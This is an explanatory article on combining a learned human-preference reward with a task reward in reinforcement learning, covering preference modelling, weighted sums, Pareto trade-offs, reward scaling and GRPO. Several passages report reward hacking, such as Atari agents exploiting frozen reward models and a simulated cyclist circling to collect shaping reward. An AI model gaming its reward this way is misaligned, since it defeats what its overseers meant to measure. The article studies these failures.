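# Combining a Learned Human-Preference Reward with the Original Task Reward

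## Task rewards, learned preference rewards and the reasons for combining them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The task reward is the one that exists before anyone gives feedback. It usually comes from the environment, as the score does in a video game, or from a function that an engineer has written. Researchers can also ask people which of two behaviours they prefer and fit a neural network to the answers, and this network supplies the preference reward. Engineers add the two rewards together in the hope that the agent will do the task in a way people approve of.

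### A robot that must reach a goal near people

Take a wheeled robot that has to cross a room to a goal while people walk about. At each step the robot registers the state of the room (its own position, the goal, the people nearby) and takes an action, such as a speed and a direction. Its policy is the rule that links the two. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) define a policy as a probability for each action in each state. One run from the starting position until the robot arrives, crashes or runs out of time is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

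return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ and r₁ are the rewards at the first and second steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

A task reward for such a robot can be short. *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (2022) describes one with a positive reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for collisions, a penalty of 2.5 for running out of time, and zero at every other step. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A robot that squeezes past a pedestrian and arrives at step 20 earns 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. A robot that swings wide and arrives at step 30 earns about 7.4. Neither touches anyone, so the collision penalty never applies, and training favours the closer pass. To keep the agent from taking the shorter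 route for a faster, higher return, the 2022 system gives extra reward to behaviour recorded from human demonstrations.

### How people's choices become a reward

It is hard to write a penalty for a robot coming too close to a person, because the right distance depends on the robot's speed, its direction and whether the person has seen it. Few people could put their own sense of this into a formula, but most can watch two runs and pick the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned choices of this kind into a reward for training large neural networks, and much later work follows its procedure.

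A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks one, calls them equally good, or declares them impossible to compare (the researchers discard those pairs). A neural network, the reward model, takes in what the agent observed and did at each step and puts out a number. Write R(A) for the sum of these numbers over clip A, and R(B) for the sum over clip B. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns the two sums into the chance that a person picks A:

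P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose that in clip A the robot keeps well away from a pedestrian and the network's outputs add up to 1.2, while in clip B the robot brushes past and they add up to −0.8. The difference is 2, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, that the person prefers A. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, which is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all the comparisons collected so far, which raises the outputs for whatever the chosen clips have in common.

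Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.88 in the example to 0.84 and keeps the prediction away from certainty however large the difference in reward. They also left out discounting within a clip, which assumes that people do not care when in those two seconds something happens. The formula uses only differences in reward, so the comparisons do not fix a natural zero or unit for the learned reward, which complicates adding it to another reward.

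People may not judge clips by adding up the rewards in them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends; in the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because the scrape is penalised and the coming crash lies outside the clip, yet most people would presumably choose the second. The paper proposes scoring a clip by its regret instead, which is how far the decisions in it fall short of the best available ones. When people compared clips from a simple grid world, regret predicted their choices better than the sum of rewards did. Summing rewards could cause the same problem in a preference reward for the robot, since a clip may end just as the robot turns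 towards somebody. The Bradley–Terry model with summed rewards nevertheless remains the common choice.

### Replacing the task reward or adding to it

Christiano and colleagues trained their agent using only the learned reward, and used the environment's reward only afterwards to measure performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with 700 human comparisons, though these results come from a single run per task. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, results varied, and in Q*bert the agent never got past the first level. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

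The practice described here keeps both rewards, and the agent trains on their weighted sum:

combined reward = task reward + λ × preference reward

The engineer chooses the preference weight λ, which is zero or greater. At zero, the agent trains on the task reward alone. As λ grows, the policy with the highest return can change from one that does well on the task to one that does well on the learned preference reward. A high combined reward does not show which of these the agent has learned, but measuring task success and human approval separately does. Task success is the share of attempts that meet the task's own criterion, and human approval is the share of new comparisons in which people choose the agent's behaviour over another's.

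The idea of adding a human reward to the environment's reward predates the 2017 work. Zhang and colleagues trace it to TAMER+RL, a 2010 method in which the human reward came from a trainer who watched the agent and rated it live. In 2019 they still wrote that effective methods for combining the two sources of reward were "yet to be explored".

### Reasons for keeping both

A task reward usually specifies an outcome but not how to achieve it. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, trained pairs of simulated robot hands on tasks such as catching an object or opening a bottle. With the task reward alone, the hands often succeeded, but their fingers twisted round each other after a throw or gripped things in ways no person would. The researchers then asked five people which of two videos looked more human-like,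 fitted a preference reward to the answers and added it to the task reward. The reward model received only a hand's joint positions and motor commands, over windows of about a third of a second. Because it received no information about the object, it could not distinguish a caught ball from a dropped one, and the hands could not have learned the tasks from it alone. The task reward had no term for natural movement, which the researchers thought hard to specify manually.

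Combining the two rewards also saves human time. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds for each, which makes roughly 700 to 1,200 choices an hour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, in the 2018 follow-up *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, put the yield at a few hundred bits per hour per person. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) describes the same problem, that researchers are trying to recover a continuous function from yes-or-no answers. A task reward needs no further human work once someone has written it, and the agent receives it at every one of millions of steps. It is wasteful to use scarce human answers to teach a robot that it should reach its goal when one line of code would do.

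People can also only compare what the agent already does. If random movement never takes a game character to the first key, no clip shows it reaching the key, so nobody can vote for that behaviour. In two of the nine games that Ibarz and colleagues tried, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress, and the researchers added recordings of expert play to overcome this. Those games are very hard to explore even for an agent that receives the score, so a task reward would not necessarily have helped. A task reward helps when it rises as the agent gets nearer to success.

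*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of that in robot manipulation. The researchers tested PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns from comparisons alone, against versions that also received either a simple reward for closing the distances between gripper, object and goal, or a reward function written by a language model. When they cut the feedback from 50 comparisons per round to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with an added reward stayed at 85% or more. This feedback came from a script that consulted the true reward. In a smaller test, five volunteers instead supplied 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the version with a distance reward again learned faster.

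A learned reward can be unreliable for behaviour that people have not judged. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them. In three games the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour for which the learned reward was too high. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent raises the measured reward without doing what that reward was meant to measure.

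A task reward limits that damage, because an endless rally in Pong adds nothing to the score. But if the robot finds an odd movement that the comfort network overrates and still reaches its goal on time, the task reward will not change, so it cannot correct the fault. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only with frozen reward models, so the other remedy is to collect new comparisons throughout training. Of the two remedies, only this one works for faults in how the robot moves.

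### Authoritative and rough task rewards

The task reward is often unreliable. The 2019 paper on demonstrations and preferences describes a simulated robot that had to slide a block along a table and learned to slide the table instead. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a traffic example in which a reward for high average speed could lead cars to block the on-ramps of a motorway. Agents can also learn better from human judgement than from the written reward. In the driving game Enduro, raters working for Christiano's team favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences outscored one trained on the game's own points.

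How to combine the two rewards depends on whether the task reward measures what the engineer requires or is only a first guess at what people want. In the first case the task reward is authoritative, and no amount of human approval makes up for a loss of task reward. In the second it is rough, and a person who prefers the lower-scoring behaviour has probably found a mistake in it.

In social robotics, the task reward is usually authoritative. In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) first train a policy on a baseline reward and then ask people to compare trajectories, so that the comparisons address what the baseline leaves open. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) likewise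 lets a user change how a robot drives without retraining it, while reaching the goal and avoiding collisions remain essential.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study written rewards that only roughly match the true reward, which can't be observed. They call a written reward misspecified if the best policy for it earns less true reward than the best possible policy would. The true reward equals the written one plus some correction, which they learn from human comparisons. Much of a written reward may be sound, so their training penalises corrections on pairs that the written reward already ranks as people do. On the other pairs, it favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the chosen one, because they think most harmful errors come from rewarding something too generously.

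Both cases end in a sum of two rewards, but they differ in what the researchers fit to the comparisons. Suppose the robot's task reward, which is for ground covered, scores the clip with the close pass 1 point higher than the clip with the wide berth, and people choose the wide berth 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rate corresponds to a reward difference of 2. If the engineer fits the preference reward by itself, it favours the wide berth by 2 and the combined reward favours it by 2λ − 1, so which clip scores higher depends on the weight λ. If the engineer fits the sum, the learned part has to favour the wide berth by 3 to offset the task reward and leave a difference of 2, so the comparisons determine which clip scores higher. Cao and colleagues also fit the sum, and they count not having to tune a weight by hand as an advantage.

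A learned preference reward can overrule the written task reward, which is an advantage only if human judgements should take priority. In one test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the written reward so that it favoured moving away from the object. The agent still reached 100% success because the learned reward corrected the reversal. This is very useful when the written reward is a rough guess, but it could be harmful when the written reward is right and people have compared behaviours carelessly.

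A single task reward can contain both kinds of term. In the navigation reward described earlier, the collision penalty is about as authoritative as a reward term can be. The penalty of 2.5 for running late is an estimate of how much delay matters, and the people in the room may well have a better estimate.

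## The weighted sum and how the weight changes the best policy

### Two ways to write the sum

Researchers write the combined reward in two ways. The additive form is the sum introduced earlier. The convex form splits a total weight of 1 between the two rewards:

additive form: task reward + λ × preference reward

convex form: (1 − w) × task reward + w × preference reward

Here w lies between 0 and 1. For any w below 1, dividing the convex form by 1 − w gives the additive form with λ = w/(1 − w). This divides every policy's score by the same positive number, so the two forms rank policies in the same order. For example, w = 0.2 corresponds to λ = 0.25, and w = 0.5 to λ = 1. Only w = 1, which removes the task reward, has no counterpart in the additive form, because λ would have to be infinite.

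*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) uses the convex form for household robots with more than two rewards. For a robot that has to find an object at night without waking a child, the paper suggests weights of 0 on speed, 0.3 on exploring the house and 0.7 on safety. For a user in a hurry, all the weight goes on speed. The system learns the weights from human feedback and keeps the separate rewards fixed, but the arithmetic is the same when one of the rewards is learned.

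The two forms can still behave differently during training. Raising λ in the additive form makes the combined reward larger overall, whereas raising w in the convex form also shrinks the task reward. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) studies the same choice in supervised learning, where a network learns a main task alongside a helper task. With a weight of 1 − w on the main task, a larger w slowed learning on that task, which was itself useful, and the best w was never below one half. With the main task's weight fixed at 1, the results followed a different pattern. These numbers may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but an engineer who converts a weight from one form to the other may also have to change the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the network.

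### The weight as an exchange rate

The weight λ is the amount of task return that one unit of preference return is worth. At λ = 0.25, giving up 1 unit of task return raises the combined return only if it brings more than 4 units of preference return. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine, where each reward is the number of kilos of one mineral, each weight is that mineral's price per kilo, and the weighted sum is the value of everything the mine produces. Market prices set the weights for minerals, but nothing comparable sets λ, because human comparisons don't determine the unit of the preference reward. Doubling every output of the reward model has the same effect on the best policy as doubling λ.

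The exchange rate holds for whole episodes as well as single steps. A return is a sum, so adding the two rewards at each step and then totaling them gives the same number as totaling each reward separately and then adding the totals, provided both use the same discount factor. Roijers and colleagues show that this also holds for expected returns. This property is a large part of the weighted sum's appeal. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any standard algorithm for a single reward can train on the sum without modification.

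### Four policies and two thresholds

Suppose the robot crossing the room can choose among four policies, whose returns we have invented for illustration. Policy A takes the shortest route regardless of who is in the way, C waits for people to pass, and B and D fall in between. The last five columns give the combined return, task return + λ × preference return, for different values of the weight λ.

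| Policy | Task return | Preference return | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2/3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 9.4 | 10 | 11 | 11.67 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 6 | 7.5 | 10 | 11.67 | 15 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 10 | 11 | 13 |

B scores higher than A when 9 + 4λ exceeds 10, which happens above λ = 0.25. C scores higher than B when 5 + 10λ exceeds 9 + 4λ, which happens above λ = 2/3. So A is best below 0.25, B is best between 0.25 and 2/3, and C is best above 2/3. In the convex form, these thresholds are w = 0.2 and w = 0.4.

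Plotted against λ, each policy's combined return is a straight line that starts at its task return and has a slope equal to its preference return. The best policy at a given λ is the one with the highest line, so it can change only where two lines cross. Between these crossings, changing λ changes the combined returns but not which policy is best. As λ grows, steeper lines overtake flatter ones, so the best policy's preference return never falls and its task return never rises.

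The task return can change a lot when λ crosses a threshold. At λ = 0.66 the best policy is B, with a combined return of 11.64. At λ = 0.67 it is C, with 11.70. The task return drops from 9 to 5, but an engineer who watched only the combined return would see almost no difference.

The thresholds also make it hard to explore the options by trying evenly spaced weights. Suppose an engineer trains eleven agents, with w = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and each run finds the best policy for its weight. Six runs produce C, two produce A, one produces B, and the runs at 0.2 and 0.4 end in ties. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, describe this as a general problem and trace it to the slope of the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal policies.

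If a robot can adjust its speed and distance continuously, its Pareto front may be a smooth curve instead of a few separate points. The best policy is at the point where the slope of the curve matches λ, so gaining one more unit of preference return there lowers task return by λ units. Behaviour changes gradually but unevenly with λ. A small change in λ moves the best policy a long way where the curve is nearly straight, while a wide range of weights gives almost the same behaviour where it bends sharply.

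### A policy that no weight selects

Policy D is on the Pareto front of the four because A and B have higher task returns but lower preference returns, and C has a higher preference return but a lower task return. However, D does not have the highest weighted sum for any λ, since it beats C only when λ is below 0.5 and beats B only when λ is above 1.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of agents with several rewards, the weighted sum is called linear scalarisation, and this limit is well known. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term "convex hull" for the set of policies that maximise the weighted sum for at least one choice of weights. This set includes A, B and C but not D. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that some Pareto-optimal policies may maximise no weighted sum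 when an agent can use only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) constructs another small problem with such a policy, which methods based on a weighted sum cannot learn.

Someone could have a good reason to want such a policy. In Roijers and colleagues' mining example, one site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third some of both but less overall. The owner may choose the third site because it gives clients with different interests at least part of what they want, even if no pair of prices makes it the most valuable. The engineer may likewise want a robot that is moderately quick and moderately considerate on every trip.

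Other ways of combining the returns can select D. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues favour, calculates a policy's shortfall from the best achievable value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the example, the best value on each objective is 10. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 10 for A, 6 for B, 5 for C and 4 for D, so this method picks D. A constraint can also select D, which has the highest preference return among the policies with a task return of at least 7.

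The Tchebycheff rule is harder to train on because an agent cannot apply it step by step. Roijers and colleagues give a two-step example with a target of 3 on each objective. The first step earns 0 on one objective and 3 on the other, and the second step does the reverse. The agent hits both targets over the episode, but each step alone falls 3 short on one of them. Standard reinforcement learning relies on splitting the return into per-step rewards, so such a rule needs a different algorithm.

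### What randomising between B and C changes

The robot could also toss a coin before each trip and follow B on heads and C on tails. Its task and preference returns would then both average 7, which matches D on the task and beats it on preference. Any mixture that uses B between half and two-thirds of the time does at least as well as D on both averages, so D is no longer on the Pareto front once the engineer allows mixtures.

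This holds in general. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the returns achievable when policies can choose actions at random form a convex set, so any point on a straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. A point like D therefore can't be on the front, because another achievable point lies beyond it. Lu, Herman and Yu write that researchers had believed otherwise for more than a decade and had blamed the weighted sum for missing good policies. When random choices are allowed, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

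An engineer cannot select every one of these policies by setting λ. All mixtures of B and C have the same combined return at λ = 2/3, about 11.67, and at every other weight either B or C alone does better than any mixture. The even mixture is therefore optimal only at λ = 2/3, where it ties with B, C and every other mixture of the two. Qiu and colleagues point out that all the policies on any flat stretch of a front share a single weight, so setting the weight cannot single one out. Lu and colleagues observe that almost every weight leads to a corner of the achievable set, and that a tiny error in the weight can move the agent off a flat edge and onto a corner. Most algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which cover only the corners in Lu and colleagues' two-state example.

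Lu and colleagues propose adding a reward term that favours spreading probability over several actions. This rounds off the flat edges, so that nearby weights give nearby policies. On simulated robot tasks, their method gave similar results across random seeds, while other weighted-sum methods did not. However, the agent now trains on a slightly different objective, so it behaves more randomly than would be best under the two original rewards.

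Randomising also gives an average that no single trip provides. Half the robot's trips have returns of (9, 4) and the other half (5, 10), so some pedestrians get a close pass and others get plenty of room. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment as a case where choosing at random may be unacceptable. If the engineer cares about every trip rather than the average, D remains a reasonable choice, but no weight in the weighted sum will select it.

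### How much task return a given weight can cost

Engineers have long added extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, a practice known as reward shaping. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) explains that the agent usually trains on the sum of the rewards, but the engineer judges it on the task reward alone. An agent trained with an added preference reward should be judged the same way when the task reward is authoritative, and a short derivation gives the most task return it can lose for a given weight λ.

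Let T\* and P\* be the task return and preference return of the policy that is best for the task alone. Let T and P be the returns of the policy with the highest combined return at weight λ. Since no policy has a higher combined return than this one,

T + λP ≥ T\* + λP\*

Moving terms across gives

T\* − T ≤ λ × (P − P\*)

The left side is the task return lost by training on the sum, and it is at most λ times the preference return gained. The gain cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest preference returns that any policy achieves, so

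task return lost ≤ λ × (highest preference return − lowest preference return)

In the example, preference returns range from 0 to 10, so the loss is at most 10λ, which is less than 1 when λ is below 0.1. B, the runner-up on the task, is exactly 1 behind A, so A must have the highest weighted sum. The engineer can conclude this from the task returns and the range of preference returns, without knowing any particular policy's preference return.

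The guarantee is conservative. A stays the best policy up to λ = 0.25, because the first policy to overtake it gains only 4 units of preference return, not the full 10. At λ = 0.5 the range limits the loss to 5, but the best policy, B, loses only 1. If the robot's behaviour can vary continuously, there may always be a policy only slightly worse than the best one for the task. A small λ then limits the loss but does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

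The range in this formula is the range of returns over whole episodes, which can be far larger than the range of the reward at one step. If the preference reward is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 500 steps, undiscounted preference returns can differ by as much as 500, so even λ = 0.01 allows a loss of 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the preference return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the same λ allows a loss of at most 1. Bahrpeyma recounts a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist received an extra reward for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly, and never reached the goal.

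A learned preference reward makes λ harder to set, because a neural network's output may have no fixed upper or lower limit. An engineer can measure the range on existing policies, but the next agent may find behaviour that the network scores far higher. The formula still holds in that case, but with a larger range than the one the engineer used to set λ.

It also limits the loss of return, which is not the same as a loss of task success. In the earlier example of a robot crossing a room, arriving ten steps later reduced task return by about 0.8. A loss of that size could mean that the robot always arrives but takes longer or, ignoring penalties, that it keeps to the fast route but fails to arrive on one trip in ten.

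### When the preference reward costs nothing

Sometimes the preference return can rise without lowering the task return. Suppose a fifth policy, E, has a task return of 10 and a preference return of 3. E ties with A on the task, so a small λ acts only as a tie-breaker, and any λ above zero puts E ahead of A. The engineer gains 3 units of preference return with no loss on the task. E stays the best policy until λ reaches 5/7, or about 0.71, when C overtakes it. B is no longer the best policy at any weight.

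Ties are common when the task reward depends only on the outcome. A program that marks answers right or wrong gives all correct answers the same reward, however clearly they are written. Discounting removes many of these ties, because a robot that arrives one step later receives slightly less reward. Choosing the more considerate of two nearly tied policies then means losing a small amount of task reward.

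The preference reward also causes no loss of task reward when the best policy for the task is the one people like most. In that case P cannot be higher than P\*, so the limit on the loss is zero at every λ. For example, if keeping clear of people also let the robot avoid stopping and replanning, the considerate route could be the fastest, and the weight would affect only how quickly the agent learned it.

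### Why trained agents can lose more than the bound allows

The derivation assumes that training finds the policy with the highest combined return. Real training usually stops at a policy that is good but not the best. If the combined return of the trained policy falls short of the maximum by ε, the limit becomes

T\* − T ≤ λ × (P − P\*) + ε

Making λ smaller does not reduce ε. At λ = 0.05, the first version of the bound limits the loss to 0.5, and A is the best policy, with a combined return of 10 against 5.5 for C. But if training settles on C and never finds the faster routes, the robot loses 5 units of task return.

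This could easily happen when the task reward arrives only at the goal. A robot that has never reached the goal has received no task reward, so every difference in reward it has seen comes from the preference reward. If people prefer a robot that stays out of the way, the robot may learn to stand in a corner. Lowering λ reduces the reward for standing there, but standing there remains the best behaviour the robot has found.

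Experiments show that weighted sums miss good policies in training. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested several methods on Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard grid problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. In the version used, many policies on the front are in the position of D. With eleven different weights, the weighted-sum method failed to recover the front, as the theory predicts. It also found some solutions during learning and then lost them, which the theory of which policies are best cannot explain. The Tchebycheff rule did substantially better on the difficult parts of the front, but it also lost solutions and did not find them all.

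When training is imperfect, a preference reward that encourages useful steps can also lead an agent to a better task policy than it would have found from the task reward alone. The agent trained on human preferences, mentioned earlier, could not have scored higher on Enduro if training on points always found the policy with the most points. An engineer therefore cannot use the formula to work out how a preference reward has affected a particular robot's task performance. To find out, the engineer has to train a second robot at λ = 0 for the same length of time and compare how often each one reaches the goal.

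## Putting the two rewards on a common scale

A preference weight of 0.5 could give the preference reward little influence or let it outweigh the task reward, depending on how large the two rewards are and how much they vary. A game's designer chooses the unit of its score, but comparisons, as noted earlier, don't determine a unit or a zero for the preference reward.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

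Suppose an engineer adds 0.1 to the reward model's output at every step. The total reward of every 25-step clip rises by 2.5, so the difference in total reward between two such clips does not change, and the Bradley–Terry model's preference probabilities stay the same. Comparisons of equal-length clips therefore cannot determine the constant in the learned reward.

The constant matters when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Without discounting, an extra 0.1 a step pays 10 for a 100-step route and 5 for a 50-step one. At λ = 1, the longer route gains 5 units of combined return that reflect nobody's judgement. Discounting does not remove the problem. The robot described earlier earned 10 for reaching its goal, with γ = 0.99, so it had a reason to arrive early. With an extra 0.1 per step, its return for arriving at step n is

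10 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99) = 10

whatever n is. The robot no longer gains anything by hurrying. With a larger constant it would do best never to arrive, apart from the penalty for running out of time. A negative constant rewards ending the episode early, and a collision may be the quickest way to do that.

Knox and colleagues prove that the summed-reward model may fail to recover a reward that gives the correct best policies when episodes from the same state can differ in length. If all episodes last equally long, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change which policies are best.

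The comparisons carry information about scale only through the noise in people's answers. In the earlier example, people chose the wide berth 88% of the time, which corresponded to a reward difference of 2. That figure depends on the steepness of the assumed logistic curve, and with a curve twice as steep, a difference of 1 fits the same answers. If the engineer also assumes, as Christiano and colleagues do, that 10% of answers are random, the original curve gives a difference of about 2.5, because some of the disagreement is now attributed to carelessness. If the engineer makes no such allowance, careful raters will produce a larger preference reward than careless ones, even if both groups want the same thing.

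If everyone always picks the same clip from a pair, a larger difference between the two clips' predicted rewards always fits the data better, so no finite difference fits best. The final scale of the learned reward then depends on how long the engineer trains the reward model and on regularisation (penalties that keep a network's parameters or outputs small).

### The effective weight

To see how strongly each reward affects learning, an engineer can measure its spread, the standard deviation of its return across the agent's current behaviour. Suppose the task return has a spread of 0.5, the preference return has a spread of 3, and λ is 0.5. The preference term then has a spread of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, three times that of the task term:

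effective weight = λ × preference spread / task spread = 0.5 × 3 / 0.5 = 3

Equal influence would require λ = 1/6.

The engineer should measure each reward's spread over whole episodes. If a robot receives a task reward of 10 at the goal and nothing earlier, that reward varies a lot from step to step. But if the robot reaches the goal at step 50 in every episode, its task return is always the same, and only the preference reward distinguishes one episode from another.

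The effective weight describes what the agent is currently learning from. The best policy depends on λ and the unscaled returns, as in the previous section, so a high effective weight does not prove that λ is too large. Part of the spread may also be noise.

### What each remedy changes

The usual remedy is to keep a running mean and standard deviation of the preference reward:

normalised reward = (preference reward − running mean) / running standard deviation

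Christiano and colleagues normalised their learned reward in this way because the comparisons do not determine its offset. They also trained several reward models and normalised each one before averaging them, so that the model with the largest outputs would not dominate the average. They had no task reward to add, so they did not have to choose the relative weight of the two rewards.

Subtracting the mean gives average behaviour a reward of zero, but this is not a true zero. As the agent improves, the average rises, and behaviour that once received a positive reward starts to receive a negative one. Dividing by the standard deviation causes a more serious problem when there is a second reward. Suppose the preference reward has a standard deviation of 3 early in training and 0.6 later, once the agent behaves similarly on every trip. At λ = 0.5, the effective weight on the original preference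 reward rises from 0.5/3, or 0.17, to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. In the earlier table of four policies, A, the fastest route, was best at weights below 0.25, and C, which waits for people, was best above 2/3. The drift would therefore change the best policy from A to C and halve the task return, even though λ stayed at 0.5.

The engineer can stop this drift by fixing the mean and standard deviation after an initial period. But if the reward model keeps training on new comparisons, as it did in Christiano and colleagues' work, its outputs may grow, and a fixed standard deviation will not adjust to them.

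Clipping limits the normalised reward to a range such as −1 to 1, so one extreme output cannot dominate an episode. It also gives the preference reward a known range at each step, which the earlier bound on lost task return depends on. But all behaviour beyond a limit gets the same reward, so a robot may get the same penalty for coming much too close to someone as for touching them.

Another approach is to penalise large outputs while fitting the reward model, which also fixes the additive constant. Clip scores of 1.2 and −0.8 predict the same choices as 1 and −1, but the second pair has the smaller sum of squares, so it incurs a smaller penalty. The penalty also shrinks the difference between clips, though less so when there is more data. Suppose 22 of 25 people choose clip A, and the engineer adds 2.5 times the sum of the squared clip scores to the total loss. The best-fitting difference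 falls from 2 to about 1.2. With 250 people and the same 88% preference, it is about 1.8, so collecting more comparisons raises the learned reward's effective weight by half.

Christiano and colleagues penalised large network parameters and kept adjusting the penalty's strength to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Changing that strength can also change the scale of the learned reward. Knox and colleagues point out that once the loss contains a second term, rescaling the reward is no longer the same as assuming a different amount of noise, because rescaling also affects the other term.

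A penalty on roughness limits how sharply the reward changes between similar situations. It discourages isolated peaks that an agent could exploit, but it can also blur a real boundary, such as the distance at which a pedestrian starts to feel crowded.

An engineer can also scale the preference reward with the current task reward, as Ding and colleagues did for their simulated hands. Suppose the engineer multiplies the preference reward by a fixed fraction of the average task return, which rises from 0.2 to 8 during training. One unit of preference reward then adds 40 times as much to the total at the end as at the start. The preference reward has almost no effect early on, when it might have helped the robot find the goal. If the task return can be negative, the engineer has to use its absolute value, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for what people dislike.

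### How group-relative training cancels λ

Language models often train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several answers to one prompt, each answer gets a combined reward R, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the group mean removes any constant added to the preference reward, so it no longer matters that this reward has no fixed zero. However, dividing by the standard deviation creates a new problem.

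Suppose every answer in the group is correct and so has the same task reward t. If answer i has preference reward pᵢ, and p̄ and s are the group's mean and standard deviation of the preference reward, then

combined reward: Rᵢ = t + λpᵢ

minus the group mean: Rᵢ − R̄ = λ(pᵢ − p̄)

group standard deviation: λs

advantage: λ(pᵢ − p̄) / λs = (pᵢ − p̄) / s

λ has cancelled. A weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1, while a weight of exactly 0 makes them all zero. Most implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, so the cancellation is only approximate.

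In a group that mixes right and wrong answers, λ still affects the advantages. Suppose λ is 0.1 and four answers have preference rewards of 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If only the first two are correct, they get advantages of 0.92 and 0.81. If all four are correct, the same two answers get 0.87 and −0.87. In the all-correct group, training therefore makes the answers with the lower preference reward less likely, even though they are correct and λ is small.

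Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this cancellation for their system. They trained a small model on 30 competition problems without an answer key. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the model's most common answer and −1 otherwise. A second reward came from the model's confidence, or from how its uncertainty varied over the answer. With λ = 0.1 and clipping, this second reward could change the total by at most 0.05, yet it determined the advantages whenever all the answers agreed. This can be useful, since such groups otherwise provide no training signal. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was about 2 points higher with both rewards than with the agreement reward alone.

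The problem also affects groups that are nearly uniform. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of a group with 15 correct answers out of 16, where a penalty on long answers can give correct answers of above-average length negative advantages. Such groups become more common as the model improves at the task, so the preference reward gains influence during training even if λ and the reward model stay the same.

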